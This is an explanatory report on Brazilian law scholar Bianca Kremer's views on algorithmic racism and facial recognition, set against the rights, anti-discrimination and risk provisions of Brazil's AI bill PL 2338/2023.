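# Bianca Kremer's positions on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

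## Who Bianca Kremer is and where the bill came from

Bianca Kremer is a Brazilian law scholar who works on algorithmic racism, the racial discrimination that automated systems produce or reinforce. PL 2338/2023 is Brazil's proposed general law on artificial intelligence. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, and it was still pending in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in August 2026. Kremer's link to the bill is the commission of jurists, a body of experts that the Senate set up in 2022 to draft an AI law. She testified before the commission in May 2022, a year before the bill existed. Working out what she thinks of the bill therefore means comparing her words with a later text, and a match between them does not mean she endorsed it.

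### Career and research

Kremer took her first law degree at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro in 2013 and her doctorate at PUC-Rio, the city's Catholic university, in 2021, according to her entry on the national academic CV platform, Lattes' *Bianca Kremer Nogueira Corrêa* (2023). Her thesis, whose title translates as "Law and technology in an Amefrican perspective: autonomy, algorithms and racial biases", is about how automated systems can perpetuate or worsen racism and sexism. "Amefrican" comes from Lélia Gonzalez, a pioneer of Black feminism in Brazil. Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, credit Kremer with bringing Gonzalez into Brazilian writing on law and technology. They follow Kremer in looking to thinkers like Gonzalez, more than to AI specialists, for the principles an AI law should start from, because Brazil received about 40%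 of the Africans shipped to the Americas as slaves, yet a "myth of racial democracy", the belief that the country has no racism, is still widespread there.

Kremer has taught digital law at IDP, a law school in Brasília, since 2021, including a course on online discrimination against minorities. From April 2021 to August 2022 she was also a policy and advocacy adviser at Coding Rights, a Brazilian digital rights organisation, on a fellowship in data protection and feminism. She testified in 2022 on behalf of IDP and Coding Rights. That year she also won a Google research award for a project on reducing racial bias in Brazilian AI.

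Much of her later research is about biometrics, the use of faces and other bodily traits to recognise people. In early 2024 she spent a month in Germany as a research fellow, comparing how public administrations there introduce and oversee such systems. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Dr. Bianca Kremer Nogueira Corrêa*, her work aims to develop methods for auditing biometric systems in public services for discrimination. She takes a harder line on policing. Since 2021 she has worked on *Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira* ("Take my face out of your sights"), a campaign to ban facial recognition in public security. In *Relatório de Participação em Viagem Internacional*, Kremer (2024) recounts accepting an international privacy award for the campaign, in Brussels in May 2024. Her research and the campaign are compatible if the audits are for public services generally and the ban is for the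 police, although auditing a system assumes that somebody will go on using it.

As a fellow at Data for Black Lives, a US organisation, Kremer is investigating what algorithmic racism costs Brazil's economy, especially in platform work, where software assigns jobs and rates workers. According to Data for Black Lives' *Bianca Kremer*, the hypothesis is that systems which shut Black people out of decision-making also hold back the country's productivity and technical capacity. If that is right, discrimination is a loss to everyone, and it would be harder to treat anti-discrimination rules purely as a burden on innovation. The project is still a research plan, and the organisation gives no estimate of the losses alongside it.

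Kremer also sits on CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, whose members come from government, business, academia and the "third sector" of civil society organisations. She represents the third sector for the 2024–2026 term, according to her *Relatório de Participação em Viagem Internacional* (Kremer, 2025). She coordinates the committee's working group on diversity and has belonged to its AI group since February 2024. She was still taking part as a third-sector member on 19 June 2026, according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 19 de junho de 2026* (2026). The committee's next elections were in the same year.

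### Three bills and a commission

In February 2020 the deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced Bill 21/2020, whose sixteen articles drew on OECD principles and dealt largely with research, productivity and the labour market. According to Figueira and colleagues, Luisa Canziani, who became the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber (the member who prepares the text for a vote) in March 2021, recast it around legal certainty and investment. Her version called for as little regulation as possible. It left the choice of which uses of AI to prohibit, and which to treat as high-risk, to later laws or companies' own codes.

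The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* describes the outcome as a bill that made regulation the exception. Each sector's regulator would oversee AI in its own field, and companies would have no specific obligations and face no sanctions. The Chamber approved the bill in 2021. The Center says there were no public hearings, but this seems to be wrong, because Kremer's CV lists one on the bill that year. She spoke there for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights organisations that includes Coding Rights.

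Academics and civil society groups objected that the bill would leave Brazilians with less protection than they already had. Some criticized the liability rule in the Chamber's text, which would have required a person harmed by an AI system to prove that somebody was at fault. They expected this to make compensation hard to get.

The Senate chose not to vote on Bill 21/2020. It had two bills of its own, 5.051/2019 and 872/2021, and it asked a commission of jurists to draft one text to replace all three. Figueira and colleagues say the commission started in March 2022, while the Center says April. It had eighteen members, including data protection officials, lawyers and academics. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the data protection scholar Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur.

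None of the eighteen members was Black or Indigenous, as Coalizão Direitos na Rede pointed out at the time. Figueira and colleagues see the more diverse list of speakers at the public hearings as an attempt to make up for this. It could only do so in part, because speakers had fifteen minutes each and the members did the drafting. The commission invited Kremer to talk about rights and duties, and she spoke on the last of three panels on 12 May 2022, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). That panel covered transparency, human review of automated decisions and the correction of bias. She was not on a separate panel that morning devoted entirely to bias and discrimination.

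The commission delivered its report in December 2022, and the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, filed the commission's draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. On 16 August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, to revise it. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the CTIA approved a new version on 5 December 2024, the full Senate passed it on 10 December and shelved the three older bills, and the text went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still the Chamber's rapporteur on 25 August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

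### Risk-based rules and individual rights

The commission borrowed the bill's risk-based approach from the European Union's AI Act. A risk-based law sorts the uses of a technology by the harm they could do and sets stricter rules for those that could do more. The bill prohibits uses that pose excessive risk. High-risk uses are lawful if the organisation behind them meets extra duties, such as an impact assessment. All other uses carry lighter duties.

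The use matters more than the software. A spam filter and a program that scores loan applicants might run on much the same mathematics, but a mistake in scoring could keep someone from getting a house, while a spam filter's mistake means a missed email. Companies and regulators do most of the work under such a law, and they have to do much of it before the system makes decisions about anyone.

A law built on individual rights starts from the affected person, meaning someone subject to an AI system's decision, prediction or recommendation, whether or not they use the system. That person might, for example, have a right to an explanation or to challenge the result. These rights do not depend on the system's risk class.

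On the day Kremer spoke, Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, gave the commission a recent Brazilian example of what happens without such rights. During the pandemic, an algorithm decided who received emergency aid, with no human review and no administrative appeal. People it turned down had to go to court, and the courts became overloaded. Venturini was citing research by InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, which also found that outdated databases and registration errors had shut people out. A right to human review would have helped many of them.

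But individual rights also have a weakness, which is most serious in cases of discrimination. Suppose a lender's system refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances. An applicant can't see this from a refusal letter, because the pattern appears only across thousands of decisions and the lender holds the data. An impact assessment can test for this before the system goes into use, as long as someone competent carries it out and someone else checks the work.

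This is why one law can combine the two approaches. Companies have duties to meet in advance, and affected people have rights they can invoke afterwards, including when a company has put its system in the wrong risk class. The commission's draft combined the two. According to the Center, the draft's individual and collective rights applied to every AI system, whatever the level of risk. The obvious objection is that rights this broad bring back some of the burden that a risk scale is supposed to spare harmless systems. How much they bring back depends on how the law words each right.

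### Facial recognition and the data protection law

"Facial recognition" covers two different operations. The first confirms one person's identity. Someone looks into a phone or a bank's app, and the software turns the face into a string of numbers and compares it with the single record stored for that person. If the two are similar enough, the phone or app unlocks. The person usually knows about the check and has asked for it.

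In the second, called remote biometric identification, a camera scans people in a street or a station, and the software compares every face with every record in a database, such as a list of people wanted by the police. The people scanned have not asked to be identified and may not know about the camera.

The arithmetic is different too. Take a system that wrongly declares a match once in a million comparisons, which sounds excellent. Now let 100,000 people walk past a camera linked to a list of 10,000 names, and assume for simplicity that none of them is on it:

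100,000 faces × 10,000 records × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 false matches

That is a thousand people the police might stop by mistake. If the software instead compares each of the same 100,000 people with only one record, as a phone does, the expected number of false matches is 0.1, even if all of them are impostors. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of any real system. If the software confuses Black faces ten times as often as white ones, a Black passer-by is roughly ten times more likely than a white one to set off a false alarm each time they pass the camera.

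According to the Center, more than 90% of the people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition were Black. This figure does not show how much the software contributed to the disparity. Police decide where the cameras go, and courts and police decide whose faces are on the watchlist, so even a perfectly accurate system could lead to very lopsided arrests.

Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, the LGPD, governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data, with stricter rules for sensitive data, which includes racial origin and biometrics. It lets people object to abusive processing and ask for an explanation of automated decisions. However, Article 4 exempts processing done exclusively for public security, national defence or criminal investigation, and leaves it to a separate law. That law has not been passed, but Brazilian lawyers call it the "LGPD Penal". Kremer and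 a co-author published a chapter on it in 2023, with a title that describes a "regulatory gap" in how security professionals handle sensitive data.

The LGPD therefore covers a bank that checks a customer's face but largely exempts a police force that scans faces in a crowd. Private companies can also be sued under other laws, such as consumer law. The Center cites a São Paulo metro operator that had to pay R$500,000 after a consumer organisation sued it for collecting passengers' biometric data for advertising without their consent. Far fewer existing laws limit police cameras, so the rules an AI law sets for them matter more.

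### The record of her views

Kremer has given her views on regulating AI in testimony, interviews and publications, and much of this material is older than the bill. She spoke about facial recognition at the Chamber of Deputies in 2020 and at Rio de Janeiro's city council in 2021, when the city was considering cameras. She then spoke at the 2021 hearing on Bill 21/2020 and, in May 2022, testified to the commission of jurists. That testimony is the fullest of the four statements on what an AI law should contain. In an interview with Ricci and Torres (2022), published on 12 December 2022, the month the commission finished its work, she argues for legal protection of minorities' rights and for more transparency.

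Her thesis also came before the bill, as did a 2020 article on why data protection has to take race into account and two pieces from 2022, one on credit scoring and one, with a co-author, on facial recognition and vulnerable groups. Two works from 2023 may have come out before or after the bill, which was introduced in the middle of that year, because they are dated only by year. They are the chapter on the "LGPD Penal" and *Racismo Algorítmico*, which IRIS's *Inteligência Artificial e Discriminação Racial no Brasil* (2024) cites.

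Kremer's report on the May 2024 Brussels conference is certainly later. In it she refers to the bill by number, mentions that the Senate had approved a version, and notes a debate about how much Europe's AI Act was shaping Brazil's. She gives no opinion there on any of the bill's clauses.

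## Her testimony to the Senate's commission of jurists in May 2022

Kremer began by asking whether Brazilians really want certain AI technologies in the public sector, a question that comes before any discussion of correcting bias. According to the Senate's transcript, she called this the central question and said it had so far stayed at the margins of the debate. It leads to other questions, such as who wants the system, what they want it for, whom it could hurt and how badly.

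She presented the question as Coding Rights' proposal. It comes from research by Joana Varon, the organisation's director, and Paz Peña. Their *Not My AI* (2022) objects that the usual lists of AI principles, such as fairness and transparency, are about how to build a system and ignore who holds power over whom. Varon and Peña would first ask who requested a system, who profits from it and who loses.

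Kremer cited a survey to show that the question was urgent. Coding Rights had sent information requests to 45 federal ministries and agencies, and by October 2021, 23 had said they were using or testing some kind of AI. She told the commission that they were doing so without any rules in force for assessing the risks, and that little or nothing was known about whether anyone had studied the possible harm.

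*Contribuição da Coding Rights à Consulta Pública da CJSUBIA* (Varon 2022), a written submission that Kremer, Peña and Vanessa Koetz also signed, gives the wording of the requests. Coding Rights sent it to the commission on 30 June, seven weeks after the hearing. The requests asked each body to list every project that used AI or machine learning, including pilots, and to explain its purpose. The total of 23 therefore makes no distinction between a body testing a harmless office tool and one that screens people for benefits. It is good evidence that AI had already spread through the federal government, but it doesn't show how many of the systems were dangerous.

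### The Horus project

Kremer's main example was Horus, a system for predicting teenage pregnancy. She said Microsoft began testing it in 2015 with the Argentine province of Salta. Wired's *The Case of the Creepy Algorithm That ‘Predicted’ Teen Pregnancy* (2022) dates its public presentation to 2018, while Argentina's Congress was debating whether to decriminalise abortion.

The platform held data on more than 12,000 girls and young women aged 10 to 19. The data included their age, neighbourhood, ethnicity and disabilities, how many people shared their home, whether it had hot water, and how much schooling the head of the household had. The software searched for characteristics associated with early pregnancy and alerted the government to girls who had them, so that it could take preventive measures. It was supposed to forecast with 86% accuracy which girls would become pregnant five or six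 years later.

That number is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in every 100 girls become pregnant as teenagers. A program that never flags anybody would be right about the other 90, making it 90% accurate but useless. El Cronista's *¿Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre políticas públicas?* reports the promise differently, saying the system could tell whether a girl had an 86% probability of becoming pregnant. That is a much stronger claim, because it would mean that about 86 of every 100 girls given that score went on to become pregnant.

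The University of Buenos Aires's applied AI laboratory (LIAA) criticised the method in *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019). Kremer told the commission that the laboratory had found inflated results, gross statistical errors, biased databases and inadequate data collection that stigmatised poor women.

Testing continued anyway in three more Argentine provinces and in La Guajira, Colombia. In 2019 Brazil became the fifth Latin American country to receive the system, and Campina Grande, in the state of Paraíba, was the first Brazilian city to test it. The official purpose was to improve an early-childhood programme called Criança Feliz ("Happy Child").

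When Coding Rights asked what had happened, the Ministry of Citizenship replied that it had paid Microsoft nothing and that the data came from three social-assistance databases. The agreement had lasted six months, until March 2020. The ministry had no information on margins of error, and said it could not provide statistics on the system's use or effectiveness because the system was only a pilot. The public therefore had no way to find out whether the system, which was built on poor children's data, had worked.

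Kremer did not describe any girl in Campina Grande who lost a benefit or was treated worse because of a prediction. So little information was released that nobody outside the project could easily have found such a case. Horus is therefore better evidence that a government experimented without accountability than that its predictions harmed anyone.

### Where bias enters

Kremer used the definition of bias from her doctoral thesis, a disproportionate weight for or against something or someone. Algorithmic bias occurs when people build their view of the world, and often their prejudices, into a technology. She told the commission that this can happen at three stages of development.

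Developers first set a goal, then have to turn it into something a computer can calculate. Public bodies tend to have goals like "improve services" or "optimise resources", and somebody must decide what counts as an improvement. Kremer didn't apply this point to Horus, but it fits. A government that wants fewer teenage pregnancies could work on sex education or clinics. With Horus, the government instead tried to predict which girls would become pregnant, and so it watched the girls themselves.

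Kremer turned next to data collection, where data can misrepresent reality or accurately reflect its prejudices. Her example was Horus. Its developers trained it only on girls and women in social programmes, so it couldn't learn about men, who are also responsible for pregnancies, or richer teenagers, who also become pregnant. She said the tool would penalise poor women compared with men and better-off women.

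Developers then choose which variables the model uses. Whether a home has hot water gives some indication of how poor the household is, but it doesn't affect anyone's fertility. Removing a sensitive variable may not help much either, because in a segregated city a model without ethnicity data can still infer much of that information from the neighbourhood.

Kremer accepted that developers can reduce bias during training, but she doubted how far this could go. Someone who notices a biased result still has to find out where the bias came in and how to remove it, and tests for bias are imperfect. She also thought correction would never be finished, because discrimination runs through the society that produces the data.

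Better engineering would not settle whether the state should make these forecasts about children at all. If Microsoft had added boys and wealthy families to Horus and corrected its statistics, the forecasts would be fairer, but the state would be making them about many more children.

Renato Leite Monteiro, who led Twitter's work on privacy, gave the panel a small example of a company answering such a question with "no". He said Twitter had found that its software for cropping photos did not treat everyone fairly. The company stopped using the model to crop images because it decided that people were better at choosing how their own pictures should look. Far less was at stake than with Horus, but the example shows that removing a system can be a practical remedy for bias.

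The best counterargument is that a ministry with limited money must choose whom to help first, and social workers who choose without software have prejudices too. A reliable forecast might get help to a girl sooner. Kremer's question does not rule out this argument, but she did not say who should decide or what evidence would be enough. That morning, Jamila Venturini had proposed that public bodies carry out a human rights impact study before adopting any AI system, with the affected groups taking part, and use the result to decide whether to adopt it.

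### "Move slow, prove no harm first"

Kremer said that Silicon Valley's old motto, "move fast, break things", had no place in the defence of human rights. She suggested replacing it with Varon and Peña's "move slow, prove no harm first".

Kremer's rule places the burden of proof on the public body, which has to produce the evidence before it switches a system on. If it can't, the system stays off. If a public body could instead switch the system on and wait for complaints, anyone harmed would have to discover that the system exists, work out what it did and prove it, usually without access to the data. The Campina Grande pilot would have failed Kremer's test because the ministry did not even have a margin of error.

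The June submission she signed goes further, arguing that a system is very probably causing harm until someone proves it is not, especially if it is aimed at marginalised communities.

Nobody could satisfy the rule if it were taken literally, because nobody can prove that a system will never hurt anyone. Kremer told the commission later that afternoon that all AI involves risk. She clearly wasn't asking for a ban on all AI, which is what the two statements would imply if both were meant literally. She ended her speech by saying that AI's many economic benefits should be recognised and weighed, with the protection of fundamental rights at the centre of the debate. Her rule is more sensibly read as requiring stronger proof as the possible harm gets worse.

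### The 90.5% figure

Near the end of her speech, Kremer said that 90.5% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil were Black, and called this the most complete form of algorithmic racism. The figure comes from a 2019 study by the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of researchers who monitor public security.

The researchers counted 151 arrests between March and October 2019 in Bahia, Rio de Janeiro, Santa Catarina and Paraíba. But they had information on race, or pictures of the people concerned, in only 42 cases, according to The Rio Times' *Under growing criticism, facial recognition reaches 20 states in Brazil*. The percentage applies to those 42:

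38 ÷ 42 = 90.5%

The race of the other 109 people is unknown, so the Black share of all 151 could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the 109 was Black, to 97%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but 42 cases are a small basis for a claim about the whole country, particularly if police were more likely to record race or release pictures in some cases than in others. People tend to drop this qualification when they repeat the number. Three years later Brasil de Fato (2022), a Brazilian news site, reported that 90% of all 151 were Black.

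Geography also matters, because Bahia accounted for 51.7% of the arrests, according to Brasil de Fato, and most of its population is Black. A fair test of the cameras would compare the people arrested with those who walked past the cameras, those on the watchlist and those police arrest in the same places without the cameras.

The study also did not measure how often the software was wrong. Brasil de Fato's summary of the findings lists drug trafficking and robbery as the main grounds for arrest, at 24% each, although The Rio Times describes the 151 people as arrested "without reason". Correct matches can still add to algorithmic racism if they reinforce unequal policing.

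Later numbers also suggest a racial disparity. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* reports a count by CESeC, a research centre on public security, of 184 arrests in 2019, with more than 90% of those arrested Black, and 509 arrests between 2019 and 2022. CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, said the true number of arrests was much higher than his team could track. The disparity is probably real and large, but 90.5% is too precise a figure given such an incomplete count.

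Kremer's other example came from a 2021 Coding Rights report on what trans activists thought of facial recognition in public services, including the checks for driving licences and the "proof of life" that pensioners give to the social security agency. Nobody is arrested when these one-to-one checks fail, but a person may lose access to a document or a pension. Varon and Peña complain that the government publishes little about the checks' accuracy and doesn't break down the errors by group, so it can't know whom it is excluding.

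### Her answer to the commission's questions

After the speeches, the moderator Clara Iglesias Keller asked what a future law could do for transparency, given how hard AI systems are to understand. Each speaker had four minutes to reply, and Kremer used hers to say what she thought an AI law was for.

She said the AI law should not be an extension of the LGPD, the data protection law. In her account, the LGPD was never meant to prohibit the processing of any kind of data, and concentrates on giving people control over information about themselves. This is a simplification, since the LGPD does set conditions for using data. Bias comes from the choice of goal and variables as well as from data, so a law that dealt only with databases would miss much of the problem.

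Another speaker, Diego Machado of the Federal University of Viçosa, had just given an example that strengthens her argument, though she did not use it. A court had stopped the São Paulo metro from installing facial recognition. The operator had given hardly any information about the system and had suggested that any processing of personal data would be for public security and therefore outside the LGPD. An AI law that simply extended the LGPD could have the same gap.

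Bruno Miragem, a consumer law scholar on the panel, put more weight on continuity with the LGPD, warning that an AI law would weaken people's protection if its definitions contradicted or narrowed the LGPD's. The two positions are compatible, because an AI law can use the same definitions and still regulate things that the LGPD does not.

Kremer said the law's purpose was to reduce risk, because every use of AI or automation carries some. She asked the commission to consider the degree of a risk and, above all, its gravity. She described grave risks as threats to people's lives and to their physical and psychological integrity, judged in the context of Brazilian society, and gave the example of facial recognition in public security.

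She didn't define "degree". If it means roughly how likely a system is to go wrong, some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Assume that a police camera system scans 1,000,000 faces and wrongly matches 0.1% of them to someone on a watchlist, while a shopping website makes 1,000,000 recommendations and gets 10% of them wrong:

- Police cameras: 1,000,000 × 0.1% = 1,000 wrong matches
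- Shopping website: 1,000,000 × 10% = 100,000 bad recommendations

The website makes a hundred times as many mistakes. But a bad recommendation wastes a second of someone's time, while a wrong match could lead to a police stop, perhaps an armed one. If a wrongful stop is more than a hundred times as bad as a bad recommendation, which seems obvious, the cameras do more harm in total despite being 99.9% accurate.

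A regulator could reply that the usual definition of risk already includes gravity, since it multiplies the likelihood of a harm by its severity. On that view, police cameras might become acceptable once their error rate was low enough. But Kremer's words can also be read more strictly, to mean that some harms are so serious that a low error rate can't excuse them. The June submission is closer to this stricter reading. It includes a passage, taken from a campaign against facial recognition, arguing that even perfect software would put everyone in a public place under surveillance and treat them all as suspects.

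### What she asked for on facial recognition

Kremer told the commission that there was already a movement to ban facial recognition. In 2021 the European Union's two data protection bodies had jointly called for a ban on recognising people in public spaces. She named Oakland, San Francisco and Minneapolis as American cities with bans, and said that IBM and Amazon had stopped selling the technology for mass surveillance in 2020.

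Her request to the commission was more cautious. She said that facial recognition in public security was "perhaps" a point it needed to take into account. She did not propose a clause prohibiting it or say what exceptions a prohibition should have, although she was already part of a campaign for a ban.

The June submission is firmer and cites a new set of Brazilian bills as an example of protective regulation. From 21 June 2022, more than 50 state and city legislators introduced bills against facial recognition in public spaces, using a model text that Coding Rights and other organisations had prepared. Brasil de Fato reported that the São Paulo state bill would have barred public authorities from buying, developing or using the technology, or hiring someone else to do so. The submission supports a ban but does not propose a clause for the commission's draft of a national AI law.

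In the same report, Nunes said that 63% of the people detained on one day when police used facial recognition around Rio's Maracanã stadium had been misidentified. That sample is too narrow to give a national error rate, and the police forces his team questioned did not count correct and incorrect matches. Without that count, no force could meet a requirement to prove beforehand that the technology causes no harm.

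Police use of facial recognition has grown a great deal since the hearing. *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a survey by CESeC and the federal public defender's office (DPU), counted 337 active projects that could cover 81 million people. CESeC had documented 24 failures between 2019 and April 2025, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025), and Brazil still had no law specific to these cameras.

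### Human review

Filipe Medon, a member of the commission, asked the whole panel whether the AI law should restore a right to human review of automated decisions. The LGPD lets people ask for a review but does not guarantee that a human will do it, because a presidential veto removed the paragraph on human review. Victor Marcel Pinheiro, who was chairing that part of the meeting, pointed out that this would be difficult in practice because some systems make millions of decisions in a very short time.

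Kremer said she would have liked to discuss human review but would leave the time to her colleagues, so her testimony contains no position on it. Her general concern for affected people does not imply one, since others on the panel shared that concern and still had doubts about a universal right to it.

Miragem thought a right to review in every situation was "absolutely impracticable". He suggested reserving it for cases with high risk or serious consequences, and cited Kremer's point about gravity in support. He also raised the possibility of letting affected people request an audit of the whole system instead of a review of one decision. An audit would suit discrimination cases, but it would do less for someone refused a benefit because of a typing error.

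Machado tended to think there was no need to restore review by a person. He saw it as only one form of human intervention, and he wanted people involved throughout a system's life, with records of how developers built and tested it and regular assessments of its effects on rights. He wanted people to be able to challenge entire systems as well as individual decisions. This was close to Kremer's opening question, but Machado was thinking of a legal challenge, while she wanted the government to ask itself that question before building anything.

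## Her later statements and the bill as filed in 2023

In December 2022 Kremer told Ricci and Torres (2022), in an interview for the science magazine ComCiência, that the criticism was of the misuse of facial recognition and not of the technology itself. This seems at first to soften her position, though in May she had told the Senate about cities that ban facial recognition, and in June she had signed a submission that cited Brazilian bills against it as good examples.

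The two positions are consistent if a ban can apply to just one use of a technology. Kremer said in the interview that the state uses facial recognition for policing, while companies use it to confirm identities in apps. The American bans she had cited in May restrict city authorities and do not stop people from unlocking a phone with their face. She said misuse occurs when people experience a technology made for some purpose in a way that produces violence, above all racial violence, and she gave policing as her example.

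Kremer comes closer to stating this view outright in her chapter of *Pode um robô ser racista?* (2023), a short book from Rio's Museum of Tomorrow by Bahia, Kremer and colleagues. She rejects both the fear of technology and the belief that it sets its own course. People should worry, she writes, about how they use technologies and whether they need to stop using some of them. They are not justified in continuing to misuse a system just because somebody has already invented or bought it.

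This still leaves some doubt about whether Kremer wants police use of the cameras banned or regulated. Better rules might be enough if the misuse lies in how the police run the cameras, but if scanning crowds is itself the misuse, only a ban would stop it. Her campaign work points to a ban, but she also said in the interview that security and national defence would need their own regulation, which sounds more like rules.

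### Her doubts about a ban by law

The interviewers asked her about PL 385/2022, a bill to stop public authorities in the state of São Paulo from using facial recognition. The June submission had apparently praised this bill. Kremer didn't object to its aim. She said no law expressly allowed the public sector to use such technology, especially in policing, yet its use was growing without anyone measuring the risks to marginalised groups. But she said mass surveillance and a conservative political climate favoured a legal system that put policing above fundamental rights, and she found it hard to see such bills producing "robust" results for society as a whole.

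That is doubt about whether the bills would work, which is compatible with supporting a ban. Her chapter has a similar warning, that neither technology nor law is a "silver bullet" against racism. She thinks companies and public bodies need more diversity among the people who build technology and make decisions about it, but that this is not enough either unless the distribution of power also changes. In the interview she had criticised CGI.br, the internet steering committee she later joined, for being mostly white men over 50.

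### Who the cameras harm

Kremer told Ricci and Torres that facial recognition makes more mistakes with Black faces because white people produce it, and that Brazil imports systems designed in richer countries for other faces. Her claim about mistakes is well supported. Yamaguti and Kominek, in *Racialidade(s), tecnologia(s) e vulnerabilidade(s)*, cite tests by the US standards agency NIST of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, in which false matches were about 10 to 100 times more common for Black and Asian people than for white people. Her explanation is harder to establish, because error rates alone don't show what caused the errors. A diverse team could produce the same errors by training its software on mostly white faces.

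Her other argument does not depend on error rates. She said there was very little transparency about who is in the police databases, and asked whom the cameras make safer. Yamaguti and Kominek look at one possible source of names, the national database of arrest warrants, and argue that it carries over the selectivity of the criminal justice system. They report that Black people made up 69.1% of Brazil's prisoners in 2023 and 55.9% of its population. From those two figures, a Black Brazilian was about 1.8 times as likely as other Brazilians to be in prison:

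(69.1 ÷ 55.9) ÷ (30.9 ÷ 44.1) ≈ 1.8

Prisoners and people with outstanding warrants are different groups, so this is only a rough guide to how skewed a watchlist might be.

Kremer said trans people face a different harm because the systems are built on the assumption that everyone is plainly male or female. A check can therefore cast doubt on a trans person's identity and stop them from entering a place or getting a product. She gave no figures for this.

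In 2023 CESeC, a public security research centre, published *Racismo Algorítmico*, which Kremer wrote with Pablo Nunes and Thallita G. L. Lima. (Tarcízio Silva, another Brazilian researcher, has a book with the same main title.) Yamaguti and Kominek draw on the CESeC book for their account of the spread of police facial recognition since 2019 and of CrimeRadar, a tool meant to predict when and where crimes would happen. The Igarapé Institute, a security think tank, offered free trials of CrimeRadar in 2021. Civil society groups objected that outsiders did not know what data it used or where the data came from. The institute suspended the offer indefinitely that same year, although no law required it to, which is a small counterexample to the idea that a technology has to be used once it is built.

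### Information, explanation and review

The Senate's president filed the commission's draft five months after the interview, so this report can only compare the bill with her earlier statements. In the text that Senado Federal published, Articles 5 to 12 set out the rights of affected people.

Under Article 7, people affected by an AI system are entitled to know in advance that it is automated, who runs it, what it is for, what kinds of personal data it uses, and what the operator has done about accuracy and discrimination. This would reduce the secrecy Kremer described in the federal government. But the information is due before someone contracts for the system or uses it. A girl whose data is in a welfare database does neither, and neither does a person walking past a camera. The article does require on-site notice for systems that read emotions or sort people into biometric categories,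 but it doesn't mention systems that identify people.

Article 8 lets an affected person ask for a free explanation in understandable language. The operator has 15 days, or 30 in a complex case, to explain the main factors behind the result, the data and its source, and how much the system contributed to the decision. A person stopped by police after a false match could use this to find out where their photograph came from, but not who else is in the database. The article therefore only partly addresses Kremer's complaint about police databases.

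Article 9's right to contest a result fits her testimony better. It covers decisions with relevant legal effects or a significant impact on someone's interests, and expressly includes those based on unsuitable data or statistically unreliable methods. She reported both faults in Horus, the system for predicting teenage pregnancy.

Kremer had taken no position on human review. The commission restored it in Article 10 for decisions of the same importance, except where the operator can prove that review is impossible. The operator must then find another effective way to reconsider the decision and must repair any damage. The article is broader than Bruno Miragem had suggested at the hearing, although the exception deals with the practical problem of systems that make millions of decisions.

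Article 11 is close to what Kremer said about the gravity of risks. It requires a human to make the final decision when the effects of a system's output could be irreversible or hard to reverse, or when the output could endanger someone's life or physical integrity. Her list of grave risks also included psychological integrity, which the article doesn't mention. A lawyer could still argue that the article covers serious psychological harm because such harm is hard to reverse.

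### The ban on discrimination

Article 12 prohibits putting into use any AI system that could cause direct or indirect discrimination. Discrimination is indirect when an apparently neutral rule puts a particular group at a disadvantage without a reasonable and legitimate justification. The protected characteristics listed include race, gender, sexual orientation, social class and geographic origin. Gender identity isn't listed, but the list only gives examples, and "gender" could well cover the harm to trans people that Kremer described.

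The article covers disproportionate effects as well as intentions, so a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood, and therefore refuses far more Black applicants than white ones, can't defend itself by pointing out that race was not one of its variables. Kremer had told the commission that the choice of variables can introduce bias, and this clause addresses one of her points more fully than any other clause in the filed text.

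Disputes would arise over the exception, which lets an operator treat groups differently if it can demonstrate reasonable and legitimate reasons. A ministry running Horus would rely on the aim of preventing teenage pregnancy, which is plainly legitimate. The text leaves regulators and courts to decide whether that aim justifies watching only poor girls, though the word "demonstrated" suggests that the ministry would have to produce the evidence.

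### Excessive and high risk

Article 13 requires a supplier to classify a system's risk before the system goes on the market or into service. Because the supplier has an interest in a low rating, the article also allows the supervising authority to reclassify the system and penalise a false or incomplete assessment.

Article 14 prohibits systems that subliminally manipulate people into dangerous behaviour, systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people to the same end, and universal scoring of citizens by the state when it is "illegitimate or disproportionate". Horus would probably have fallen outside all three prohibitions, since it forecast one event and did not give girls a general score.

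The high-risk list in Article 17 has fourteen entries, including hiring, credit scoring, access to essential services, health, biometric identification, and criminal investigation and public security. CrimeRadar would very likely fall under the last of these. Horus is less certain. It could count as a health application or a tool for allocating social assistance, but a ministry might reply that the system only flagged girls for attention and decided nothing about their benefits. The authority could settle this by adding a new category under Article 18, where the grounds for doing so include harm to a vulnerable group, discriminatory potential and irreversible results.

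The filed text includes a weaker form of Kremer's point about gravity. Assessors must record the probability of harm and its gravity separately, so a low error rate would not remove a grave harm from the record. But the text gives neither factor priority, and it contains no rule that some harms are too serious for any error rate to excuse.

### Impact assessment

High-risk systems need an algorithmic impact assessment, which must cover foreseeable risks, benefits, test results and the measures taken to reduce harm, with particular attention to discrimination. Qualified people with "functional independence" must carry it out, though they may work for the supplier unless the authority requires outsiders. Where a system could do irreversible damage, Article 24 requires them to consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The conclusions are public, apart from trade secrets.

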